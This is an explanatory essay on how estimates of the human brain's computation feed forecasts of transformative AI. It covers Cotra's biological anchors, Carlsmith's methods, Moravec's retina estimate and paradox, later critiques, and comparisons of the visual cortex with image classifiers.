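# Which tasks should set the brain-compute figure in forecasts of transformative AI

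## How an estimate of brain compute becomes a forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters have little history from which to extrapolate when it will arrive, so some start from the human brain. They estimate how much computation a brain does, work out how much it would take to train a machine of about that size, and look for the year in which somebody could afford the training. A brain anchor is an assumption that ties the computation needed for transformative AI to the brain's.

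Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built the best-known forecast of this type at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with an interest in the risks of AI. She took her brain figure from her colleague Carlsmith (2020), who had asked more than 30 experts the question in his title, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* When Filan (2021) interviewed her about her report in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined "transformative" as making the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. She pictured a "virtual human" that could do what a remote worker does about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thought such a system would be enough to produce that growth, and that a slightly less capable one might be too.

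### Running a model and training it

The unit of computation here is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers by a computer. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. The notation 1e15 stands for a 1 followed by 15 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Runtime compute is the FLOP/s that a finished model uses when it works at human speed. Training compute is the total FLOP used to make the model. It is usually far larger, because training means repeatedly running the model and adjusting it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image. Training it took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

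Earlier brain-based forecasts mostly left training out. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, the best known of these forecasters, asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Cotra told Filan that forecasts in this tradition tended to fall between 2010 and 2030, and that they were too early because they underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program to run on the computer. By the time she wrote, the hardware more or less existed. In 2020 a single V100 chip, at around $10,000, could do up to 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, at around $1 billion, did 4e17. But nobody had a program that would let either machine do a scientist's work. Training uses computation to find such a program, which is why Cotra forecast training compute.

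The research group Epoch AI, in its visual guide to Cotra's report, describes her as treating the brain as a "proof of concept". Brains do science and run companies using a finite number of signals per second. If a computer could reproduce the useful part of that signalling at some number of FLOP/s, then that number is enough for the same tasks, provided someone finds the right software. The machine doesn't have to work like a brain, because the argument assumes only that the brain's way of doing these tasks is one way that works.

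### Carlsmith's budget

Carlsmith's range for brain compute runs from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and puts the chance that the job requires more than 1e21 at under 10%. He considered four methods of getting to a number:

- The mechanistic method adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the signals between brain cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do.
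- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already approximate, and scales the machine's FLOP/s up to the whole brain.
- The limit method compares the brain's energy supply with the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information (Landauer's principle), which gives a ceiling.
- The communication method uses the rate at which information moves around the brain as evidence of how much the brain can compute.

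Carlsmith relies mostly on the mechanistic method. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), starts from about 1e11 neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between them. Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 1e13 and 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. Simple models of a signal's effect on the receiving neuron use about 1 FLOP per signal. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case these models leave something out, which gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. A separate allowance of 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires gives the same range. He expects learning to fit within that range too, though he is less sure, and he doubts that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals add enough to matter.

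Carlsmith compares interpreting such a figure to planning a bridge. Suppose you want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, and the only bridge you can study is an old one nearby. If it contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 is enough, but not whether a better builder could manage with half as many. A brain is closer to a bridge made of steel, which makes the job harder because you first have to work out how many bricks would replace a given amount of steel.

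His range is therefore an amount of compute that should be enough, not necessarily the minimum. He finds the arguments that less would be enough more persuasive than the arguments that more is needed, but admits that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is the minimum. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and internal bandwidth it needs. He stresses how little neuroscientists know. They have had the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

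### Cotra's formula

Cotra's way from runtime compute to training compute is a single formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is runtime compute, which she measures per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model's subjective second covers about three or four words of text, regardless of how fast the hardware processes them.

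H is the horizon length, which is how much experience, in seconds of the model's own time, it takes to tell whether one version of the model does better than another. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's guide for lay readers, explains it through trial and error. A million tries at a task that lasts an hour take far more compute than a million tries at a task that lasts a second. But H can be short even when the finished job is long. For example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence may be able to write a whole essay one sentence at a time, without training on whole essays.

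The rest of the formula gives the number of tries a model needs in training, which grows with its number of parameters, P, the values that training adjusts. Cotra used theory and existing training runs to estimate this number as K × P^α, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8. A model with ten times the parameters therefore needs roughly six times the tries.

She works an example: training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People take hours to get good at a new game, so she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. For the size of the model she looks to animals. Mice can learn fairly complex new behaviour, and a mouse brain, with about 1e12 synapses, would come to about 1e12 FLOP/s. She guesses that the model could be smaller than a mouse brain but should be bigger than a bee's, and settles on an F of 1e11 and a P of 3e9. Then:

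- number of tries: 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10
- cost of each try: 1e11 × 3,600, or 3.6e14 FLOP
- training compute: about 2e25 FLOP

Her calculation has 1e11 inside the power where the parameter count belongs, but her total of 2e25 FLOP follows from 3e9. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which she calls optimistic for 2020, the training run would cost $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had paid that much for a model that learns video games.

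The inputs are much bigger for transformative AI. Cotra takes 1e15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain, about one FLOP per synapse per second, and sets F ten times higher, at 1e16, as a net allowance for how 2020 designs compare with the brain. She then derives P from F. Typical neural networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per run, and a model that talks and reacts at human speed would need to run between 0.1 and 10 times per second. These figures allow a wide range of ratios, and she picks about 30 FLOP/s per parameter. That makes P about 3e14, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

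Cotra calls the remaining input, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers values from one second to 32 years, because transformative work might require abilities that evolution tuned over whole generations, and divides the range into three classes. With her central values, the formula gives about 6.5e30 FLOP per second of horizon. Cotra gave the inputs probability distributions and combined those, and her medians are lower than multiplying single values would suggest.

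| Horizon class | Range of H | Middle value of H | Central values multiplied out (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

These figures are too rough to be read to the nearest factor of ten. Epoch AI, summarising the same report, puts the short class at about 1e32 FLOP and the long class at about 1e37. Even the smallest of the three was unaffordable in 2020, when 1e31 FLOP would have cost $100 trillion at 1e17 FLOP per dollar.

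Later work on H is mixed. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that models which learn by acting and receiving rewards follow a similar power law, with a similar exponent, but that the multiplier in front of it varies a lot between environments. This supports the shape of Cotra's formula but doesn't determine which value of H to use. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by an Epoch researcher, tentatively concludes that forecasters can't in practice use horizon length to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, because horizon length is too hard to measure and the formula leaves out ways developers can save compute, such as training on easier tasks first.

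### The other anchors, and the date

Cotra calls the three horizon classes the neural network anchors, and together they carry 65% of the weight in her forecast. She has three more:

- The lifetime anchor equates training compute with what a brain computes between birth and the age of 32, about 1e24 FLOP, which she then raises to a median of about 1e28, because machines learn less efficiently than children and because so cheap a route would probably have shown results already.
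- The genome anchor keeps F at 1e16 but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8, and trains it over horizons of a year or more, for a median of about 3e33 FLOP.
- The evolution anchor equates training compute with everything that animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP.

The lifetime, genome and evolution figures don't depend equally on human brain compute. The lifetime figure rises and falls in proportion to it, and so does the genome figure, through F. For the evolution figure, Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode and that 1e21 of them were alive at any moment, so revising the estimate of human brain compute would barely change that figure.

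To get from required compute to a year, Cotra projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much a developer would spend. Her median was about 2050, which now looks too late. In his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithms, which improved about threefold a year where Cotra had expected about 30%. He thinks her treatment of compute held up much better.

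### One value of F for every task

F affects the neural network anchors twice, because Cotra derives P from it. A model with a tenth of the runtime compute also has a tenth of the parameters, so it needs fewer training samples. Its training compute therefore falls by a factor of about 63 rather than ten. Changing F by four orders of magnitude, the width of Carlsmith's range, changes training compute by about seven orders of magnitude.

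Carlsmith was looking for a number of FLOP/s within which a computer could do any task that a human brain can do. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week and getting a perfect score on the Putnam mathematics competition. The figure must be high enough for the most demanding task, so it may be far more than some of the others require. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expected there to be at least some tasks that the brain performs with close to maximal efficiency and that take up most of its resources. For those tasks, the brain figure would be near the minimum compute required. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, which does not specify the tasks.

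Cotra's numbers already vary with the task. She used an F of 1e11 for learning a video game and 1e16 for transformative AI. The 1e16 also reflects a judgement about tasks. She lowered her estimate by about one order of magnitude because a transformative model needn't do everything a brain does, then raised it by a couple because human designs tend to lag behind evolution's.

A forecast for transformative AI needs a single value of F, or a single distribution for it. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve our vision and movement, but almost no time to improve our ability to do algebra or office work. If machines can match people at algebra with a small fraction of the brain's FLOP/s, but need nearly all of it to see as well as people do, then the right F depends on which of those abilities transformative AI requires.

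## The retina, and the argument that evolution made old skills efficient

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on one evolutionarily old skill, detecting edges and movement in what the eye sees. He worked out how much computation a robot needs to match the retina at this, then scaled the answer up to the whole brain. He also had an evolutionary explanation for why machines were so much worse at seeing than at reasoning. Either the estimate or the explanation could be right even if the other is wrong.

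### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports on one patch of the image. In Moravec's simplified picture, it reports whether the patch contains an edge or something moving. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, costed the job like this:

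1. A million ganglion cells make a million detections per image.
2. Robot vision programs take about 100 computer instructions per detection, so a whole image takes 100 million.
3. The retina handles about ten images per second, so matching it takes 1e9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second.

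Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is 1e14 instructions per second. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties here. The estimate falls within Carlsmith's range and is one order of magnitude below Cotra's central figure of 1e15. Moravec thought the strength of the chess computer Deep Blue supported it. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030, and the V100 chip was already about that fast in 2020.

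Moravec had published lower figures before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with the number in computer circuits and got about 1e12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he turned to the retina, found it equivalent to 1e9 operations per second, scaled up by the number of neurons and got 1e13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14. The retina figure stayed at 1e9, so the increase from 1e13 to 1e14 came entirely from the multiplier, which went from 10,000 to 100,000.

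Even the multiplier based on neuron count is uncertain. With the numbers in Moravec's 1998 paper, 1e8 neurons in the retina and 1e11 in the brain, it would be only 1,000. Carlsmith puts it between 1,000 and 10,000, and the lower value comes from counting all the light-sensitive cells. Scaling by volume also has the odd implication that the average brain neuron performs 1,000 instructions per second and the average retinal neuron performs ten.

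Moravec acknowledged that a thousand instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) explains that simulating every neuron separately would take more computation, maybe a lot more, than reproducing larger blocks of function, but would spare programmers the search for clever algorithms. He allowed that a very abstract program with humanlike intelligence might even run on the computers of 2000.

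Moravec chose the retina mostly for practical reasons. Scientists can study it in living animals because it sits at the edge of the nervous system. Its job is simple compared with the rest of the brain's, and roboticists had already written programs that did something similar. A later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, compares the retina to a Rosetta stone for translating nerve tissue into computation, though Moravec calls the step from the retina to the whole brain a "risky extrapolation".

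In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec describes the retina's work as something that nervous systems do "extremely efficiently and well". If he is right, and most of the brain is less efficient than the retina, then scaling up from the retina overstates the computing power a machine would need.

### Does the retina resemble the rest of the brain?

The journal that published the 1998 paper also published replies. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, wrote that the paper had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about how soon AI would arrive, but complained that Moravec hadn't tried to anticipate objections. Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume and preferred to count neurons, because retinal and brain tissue have different structures and constraints. Moravec answered that evolution can replace large neurons with more numerous small ones that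 use the same total energy and material, which would make the number of neurons a poor guide to how much work they do.

Carlsmith revisited the estimate in 2020 and found that its retina figure omits some of what retinas do. Moravec counted 100 instructions for each detection of an edge or motion, but retinas also anticipate where a moving object is going, signal when an expected flash fails to arrive, adjust to changes in light level and suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

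Neuroscientists have since trained neural networks to predict the signals that ganglion cells send, and these networks use far more computation. Carlsmith looked at two of them:

- Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, where the cells' own reliability would allow about 0.8. If 2,500 cells share the network, it costs about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell.
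- Batty and colleagues trained a two-layer network on primate cells and captured about 80% of the variation that a model could hope to explain. Carlsmith estimates its cost at about 1e8 FLOP/s per cell.

Moravec's figure works out at 1,000 per cell. Multiplied by a million ganglion cells, the two networks imply 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, so one retina would need about as much as Moravec allowed for the entire brain. Carlsmith then scaled all three retina figures up to the brain, using several measures of relative size:

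| Measure of size | Brain divided by retina | Brain figure from Moravec's retina | From Maheswaranathan's network | From Batty's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

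The brain-compute figures span eight orders of magnitude, partly because of disagreement about simple facts. For example, Moravec puts the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, while another source that Carlsmith consulted puts it at 0.4 grams.

Carlsmith treats the two networks as only weak evidence for a higher brain figure, because their size reflects the researchers' choices and nobody has established that a smaller network would fail. He also finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would multiply the required compute by 10,000 or 100,000, given that at least one expert he interviewed expected Moravec's numbers for robot vision to be accurate. Part of the gap may arise because the networks have to predict the signals of individual cells, whereas Moravec's programs only have to find edges and motion. Moravec's target seems better for forecasting, because a robot that has to get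 around a room doesn't need to reproduce each cell's output.

The estimate still has to be scaled up from the retina to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where most later visual processing happens. The retina probably changes less with experience than the cortex does. It has fewer connections per cell, and signals mostly flow through it in one direction, while the cortex is full of loops. If learning and loops take a lot of computation to reproduce, a figure based on the retina is too low. Moravec argued the opposite, because vision is so important to survival that the retina is probably better designed than the average piece of brain and does more computation for its size. The retina specialists Carlsmith spoke to were fairly sympathetic to scaling up. One of them, Markus Meister, saw nothing particularly simplistic about the retina compared with other neural circuits.

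### Why reasoning looked easy and seeing looked hard

Moravec's evolutionary explanation started from a contrast between early reasoning programs and early robots. By 1965 programs were proving theorems in geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to the same machines. Moravec writes that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

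Moravec contrasts this with calculating π. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places after several years of work by hand, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec judged that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. By his estimates, the computer's ability relative to a person's varied by twelve orders of magnitude depending on the task.

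The compute ratio for a task is the amount of computation the brain uses for it divided by the amount used by a machine that does it equally well. Moravec's method sets this ratio at one for the retina, because he assumes the retina does as much computation as a robot needs to do the same job. For arithmetic, the ratio would be enormous.

AI researchers now call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after a passage in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. In 1998 he pictured human abilities as a landscape and improving computers as a flood rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are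 the high peaks. He thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century.

Abilities that have been under natural selection for a long time are old skills, and abilities too new for much selection are recent skills. Put together from several of Moravec's essays, the argument for expecting a difference between them goes like this:

1. Nerve tissue uses energy, so needlessly large circuits put an animal at a disadvantage. Selection favours circuits that do the same job with less.
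2. Selection takes many generations to improve a complicated circuit.
3. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and paperwork less than 10,000.
4. The brain should therefore be efficient at seeing and moving, and wasteful at abstract thought.
5. A machine should therefore need something like the brain's computation to see and move as well as people do, and much less to match them at reasoning.

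Moravec adds that people tend to overlook how good they are at seeing because everybody can do it. Until computers arrived, he argues, people also had no competition to show them how bad they are at reasoning.

*Ripples and Puddles* suggests how the waste might arise. A clerk reads symbols with abilities that evolved for recognising berries and mushrooms, and holds a pencil much as an ancestor held a hunting stick. Meanwhile, the rest of the brain keeps running, so the smell of the ink, a noise down the hall or worries about the family can distract the clerk from the sum. According to Moravec, clerical work is hard mainly because the clerk has to suppress so much other thinking. A few cogwheels in Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator added numbers better and faster than a person because they handled only the digits.

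Moravec thought that some recent intellectual tasks rely heavily on old circuits. People who prove theorems in geometry, for example, are guided by an old ability to see shapes and symmetries, and he thought creative work depended more on these deep processes than on explicit procedure. His account therefore doesn't imply that all reasoning takes little compute.

### McCarthy's reply, and what "efficient" means

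The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because the brain is efficient, a machine would need a lot of computing power to match it. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, had attacked a similar inference years earlier, in response to Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). That paper contains an early estimate based on vision. Moravec assumed that the human visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as filtering out gradual changes in brightness, to a million-point image ten times per second. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image of that size, which made the visual system about 1.6 million times faster. Moravec reduced this figure to 100,000 because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of the image. He put the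 gap between computers and whole intelligent nervous systems at about a million.

McCarthy doubted Moravec's conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He thought new ideas were needed, and that existing ones might fail to produce either even with a billion times the processing power. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in processing power.

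He also proposed a test. If Moravec knew how to make a computer see by brute force and lacked only speed, he could run the program slowly. On Moravec's numbers, a PDP-10 would finish one image in 160,000 seconds, or under two days, and a newer model would take about nine hours. He asked why Moravec, who had already used several times that much computer time, had not produced a demonstration.

By 1998, programs could find three-dimensional objects in clutter in about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. Moravec inferred that doing this at a useful speed would take about 10,000 MIPS. Much more elaborate programs would have taken too long to run. He also pointed out that the computing power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. On his figures, that was a thousandth of what a robot would need to match one retina, so it isn't surprising that vision made slow progress while less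 demanding programs did well.

The disagreement had narrowed by 2000, when Moravec conceded that the hardware of the time might plausibly be enough for reasoning. He still thought the same claim "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to interpret even a small part of it.

McCarthy made another point, which has held up better than his optimism about the computers of 1976. Moravec had treated the presence of neurons in nearly all animals as evidence that neurons have advantages, and McCarthy replied that evolution cannot reach some good designs. Moravec's essay itself presumed that physics allows something functionally equivalent to a human being but vastly smaller and more efficient, which evolution had lacked the time and space to find. Carlsmith lists some of evolution's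 constraints, including slow and unreliable components, a tight energy supply and no chance to start again from scratch. Hundreds of millions of years of selection may have produced a visual system that is efficient for something made of neurons, but an engineer with faster and more reliable parts might still do the job with fewer operations. The compute ratio could therefore be well above one even for an old skill.

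### Erdil's two conditions

Age can't be the whole explanation either. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, written while he was at Epoch AI, gives a counterexample: basic communication is a very old skill, yet computers exchange information with one another far faster than people do. He concludes that a skill has to meet two conditions before we should expect the brain to be highly optimised for it:

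- The skill is old, so that selection has had time to work on it.
- Doing it better brings a large advantage in survival and reproduction, so that selection has been strong during that time.

Communication is old, but selection for it was weak for most of its history, because an animal gains little from communicating well when others of its species communicate badly. The general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees may be valuable, but it is too new. Perception and movement are both old and strongly selected for. The revised rule therefore covers the skills Moravec started with and explains why some other old skills are excluded.

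Erdil himself points out a gap in the argument. If evolution found a near-optimal design early on, another hundred million years would have improved it little. He takes the poor performance of AI systems on some tasks as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that long optimisation did improve the design.

Erdil also suggests guessing how much selection a skill has been through from how much people differ in it. Strong selection tends to leave small differences. Nobody expects genes to make one person's metabolism ten times as energy-efficient as another's, but they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. A large gap between the median person and the best people after the same amount of training therefore suggests that evolution has done little to optimise the skill. He uses this test to predict that machines will take over research and software earlier than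 jobs that require dexterity.

The same test explains why the paradox seems surprising. People judge how hard something is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Few people play chess well but almost everyone controls their muscles well, so chess seems hard and muscle control seems easy.

Erdil says that the test doesn't always work and should be one signal among many. One weakness is that people can have similar ability at a task for reasons unrelated to evolution. Almost any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, because the game is simple. It is also a recent invention that a tiny program can master. A small spread in ability is good evidence of strong selection only when the task leaves plenty of room to do better.

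### Narayanan's objections

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that there is anything to explain. He says that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would rate how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, and check whether the two ratings run in opposite directions, but it is difficult to decide which tasks to include. Countless tasks are easy for both, such as telling how bright an image is, and many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts. Researchers seldom discuss either kind, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless. The tasks that attract attention are easy for one side and hard for the other, so anyone who looks only at those will find the paradox confirmed.

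This is a serious problem for the usual version of the paradox, which people often repeat as fact. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), for example, presents it as something that AI currently suffers from, and cites only Moravec's 1988 book. The problem is less serious for Erdil's version. He rejects the idea that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated. He thinks natural selection has merely obscured a correlation between them, so he would expect to find tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. His two conditions also don't depend on what AI researchers find interesting. Someone could rate a broad sample of tasks by age and by strength of selection, without looking at how machines perform, and then check whether the ratings predict performance. Erdil did not do this, and he says his picture rests on less evidence than he would like.

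Narayanan's counterexample is computer vision, which people cited as proof of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. He notes that the main scientific ideas behind deep learning already existed in the 1980s, and that the improvement took so long because it required GPUs, the fast parallel chips that researchers had only recently begun to use for AI. This is a good argument against using the paradox to predict breakthroughs, but it favours Moravec on computation, because he had said all along that machines would see badly until they had much more computing power.

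Object recognition is also only one part of seeing. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests how well AI models understand people's behaviour and body movements from a first-person viewpoint. People and models both do worse as the questions get harder, contrary to what the popular version of the paradox would suggest. But people are far ahead at every level, and furthest ahead on the easiest questions. Longer reasoning helped the models most on questions about motion, where they could count or compare movements they had already detected. It mostly made no difference or lowered the score on questions about body position, which depend most on perception.

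Progress since the first chatbots has also been uneven in the way Moravec and Erdil would expect. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that almost all visible progress in AI has been in work that can be done inside a computer, while robots mostly remain in test facilities and demonstration videos. Narayanan could reply that companies made progress where they spent money and had data, and the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

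His other objection is to the evolutionary story. Reasoning may be new, but it builds on what animal brains learned to do over hundreds of millions of years, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine can acquire without that foundation. When Moravec called reasoning easy, he had in mind symbolic systems of the 1970s such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks. These systems worked in closed domains with fixed rules and broke down outside them, because open-ended problems require common sense.

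Erdil's conditions classify a skill by its age and by how strongly selection favoured it, but they don't show how much a recent skill depends on older brain circuits. If a scientist's brain relies on most of its visual and spatial circuits to do science, then a machine that works the same way could need nearly the whole brain-compute figure for a task that is only a few centuries old. Or the brain may use those circuits only because it already had them, and a machine could reason by a method that needs less compute. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* is close to the second view. It argues that intelligence in general doesn't require physical intuition, but its argument is theoretical.

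Erdil's argument predicts which tasks machines will take over first, but it also gives no estimate of how many FLOP/s each one takes. It may not even be mainly about runtime compute. He points out that the human genome holds a few hundred megabytes of information, while the brain's synapses could hold about 100 terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have specified the strength of each connection, and could only shape the brain's general layout, its basic instincts and the way it learns. So part of the advantage evolution gave to old skills may be that children need little experience to acquire them. In Cotra's formula, an advantage of that kind would raise the number of tries a machine needs in training and leave F, the runtime compute, unchanged.

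## Recognising images: human visual cortex and honeybees against image classifiers

Since about 2012, machines have recognised objects well enough to allow a comparison that Moravec could not make. He had to scale up from edge detection in the retina. By 2020 a researcher could count the FLOP used by an image classifier, a program that labels the main object in a photograph from a fixed list, and compare the total with the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Carlsmith made this comparison for humans. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, compared another classifier with the honeybee, whose brain has only about a million neurons.

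### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Some evidence suggests that classifiers and the visual cortex do similar work. The early layers of a classifier contain edge detectors much like those in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Networks trained to classify objects also predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire. In V1 and in a later area, they account for about half of the variation in firing that any model could explain, which was close to the best result for any model as of 2020.

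Carlsmith started from EfficientNet-B2, a network designed to use few FLOP. It needs about 1e9 FLOP to classify one image from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per image, it finds the right label about 95% of the time, as did one human annotator on the same task. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the network would need about 1e10 FLOP/s to match that speed.

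The next step is to estimate how much of the brain does the same job. Carlsmith put V1 at 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons and, as a ballpark, the whole visual cortex at 1% to 10%. The visual cortex does more than classify images, so he also had to guess what share of its capacity goes into classification while a person is doing it. His guesses run from 1% of V1, about 0.3% of the visual cortex, to 10% of the visual cortex.

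Carlsmith had data from one study. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in the V1 of monkeys looking at pictures. The picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons, and in those it explained about 28% on average. A classifier could predict roughly half of that 28%. Multiplying these proportions (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5) gives 7%, which Carlsmith mentions as a possible minimum for V1 but doesn't pursue.

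Finally, he multiplied the network's FLOP/s to make up for the ways in which it falls short of human vision:

- A factor of 10 roughly allows for the difference in input. The network takes in about 150,000 values per image, while about a million ganglion cells carry signals out of the retina.
- A factor of 100 is about how much more computation BiT-L uses, a bigger classifier that copes better with photographs unlike the ones it was trained on.
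- A factor of 1,000 adds another 10 for improvements beyond BiT-L. Carlsmith says he more or less pulled this number out of thin air.

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex that does the job | Share of whole brain | Correction to 1e10 FLOP/s | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

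In the middle row, for example, the corrected classifier uses 1e12 FLOP/s. The estimate for the whole brain is then 1e15 FLOP/s if the classifier does the work of a thousandth of the brain, or 1e16 FLOP/s if it does the work of a ten-thousandth.

Like Moravec's retina estimate, this calculation assumes a compute ratio of one and solves for the brain's compute. Estimating the ratio instead requires a brain figure from another source. If the brain does 1e15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith's mechanistic method supports, the low row implies a compute ratio between 10 and 100, the middle row between 0.1 and 1, and the high row between 0.003 and 0.03. On these numbers, the visual cortex could be anywhere from a hundred times less efficient than a classifier to three hundred times more efficient.

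### What a classifier leaves out

Carlsmith is even less confident in this estimate than in his mechanistic one. His main worry is that nobody knows how much of the visual cortex's work a classifier does. In mice, V1 neurons respond to the animal's movements as well as to what it sees, and their response to the same sight depends on where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. Human V1 fills in the missing steps of an interrupted motion. The cortex also keeps learning, while a typical classifier stops changing after training. Kate Storrs, a vision scientist, told him in an interview that naming the main object in an image is a tiny part of what the visual system can do.

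He doubts that the share is a meaningful quantity, and borrows an analogy to explain why: "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" There may be no true fraction to estimate, in which case even a cautious-looking lower bound, such as a millionth, is no safer than any other number.

The claim that classifiers had reached human level was also doubtful. Barbu and colleagues tested them on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that controls for the biases of earlier collections, and their performance fell by 40 to 45%. Tiny changes to an image that are designed to mislead a classifier can make it mistake a school bus for an ostrich. People can probably tell apart well over 10,000 kinds of object, including ones as specific as a particular mug, whereas the usual test has 1,000. But when Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks images for a fifth of a second, the networks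 were over five percentage points more accurate on ordinary images, although people generally did better on altered ones.

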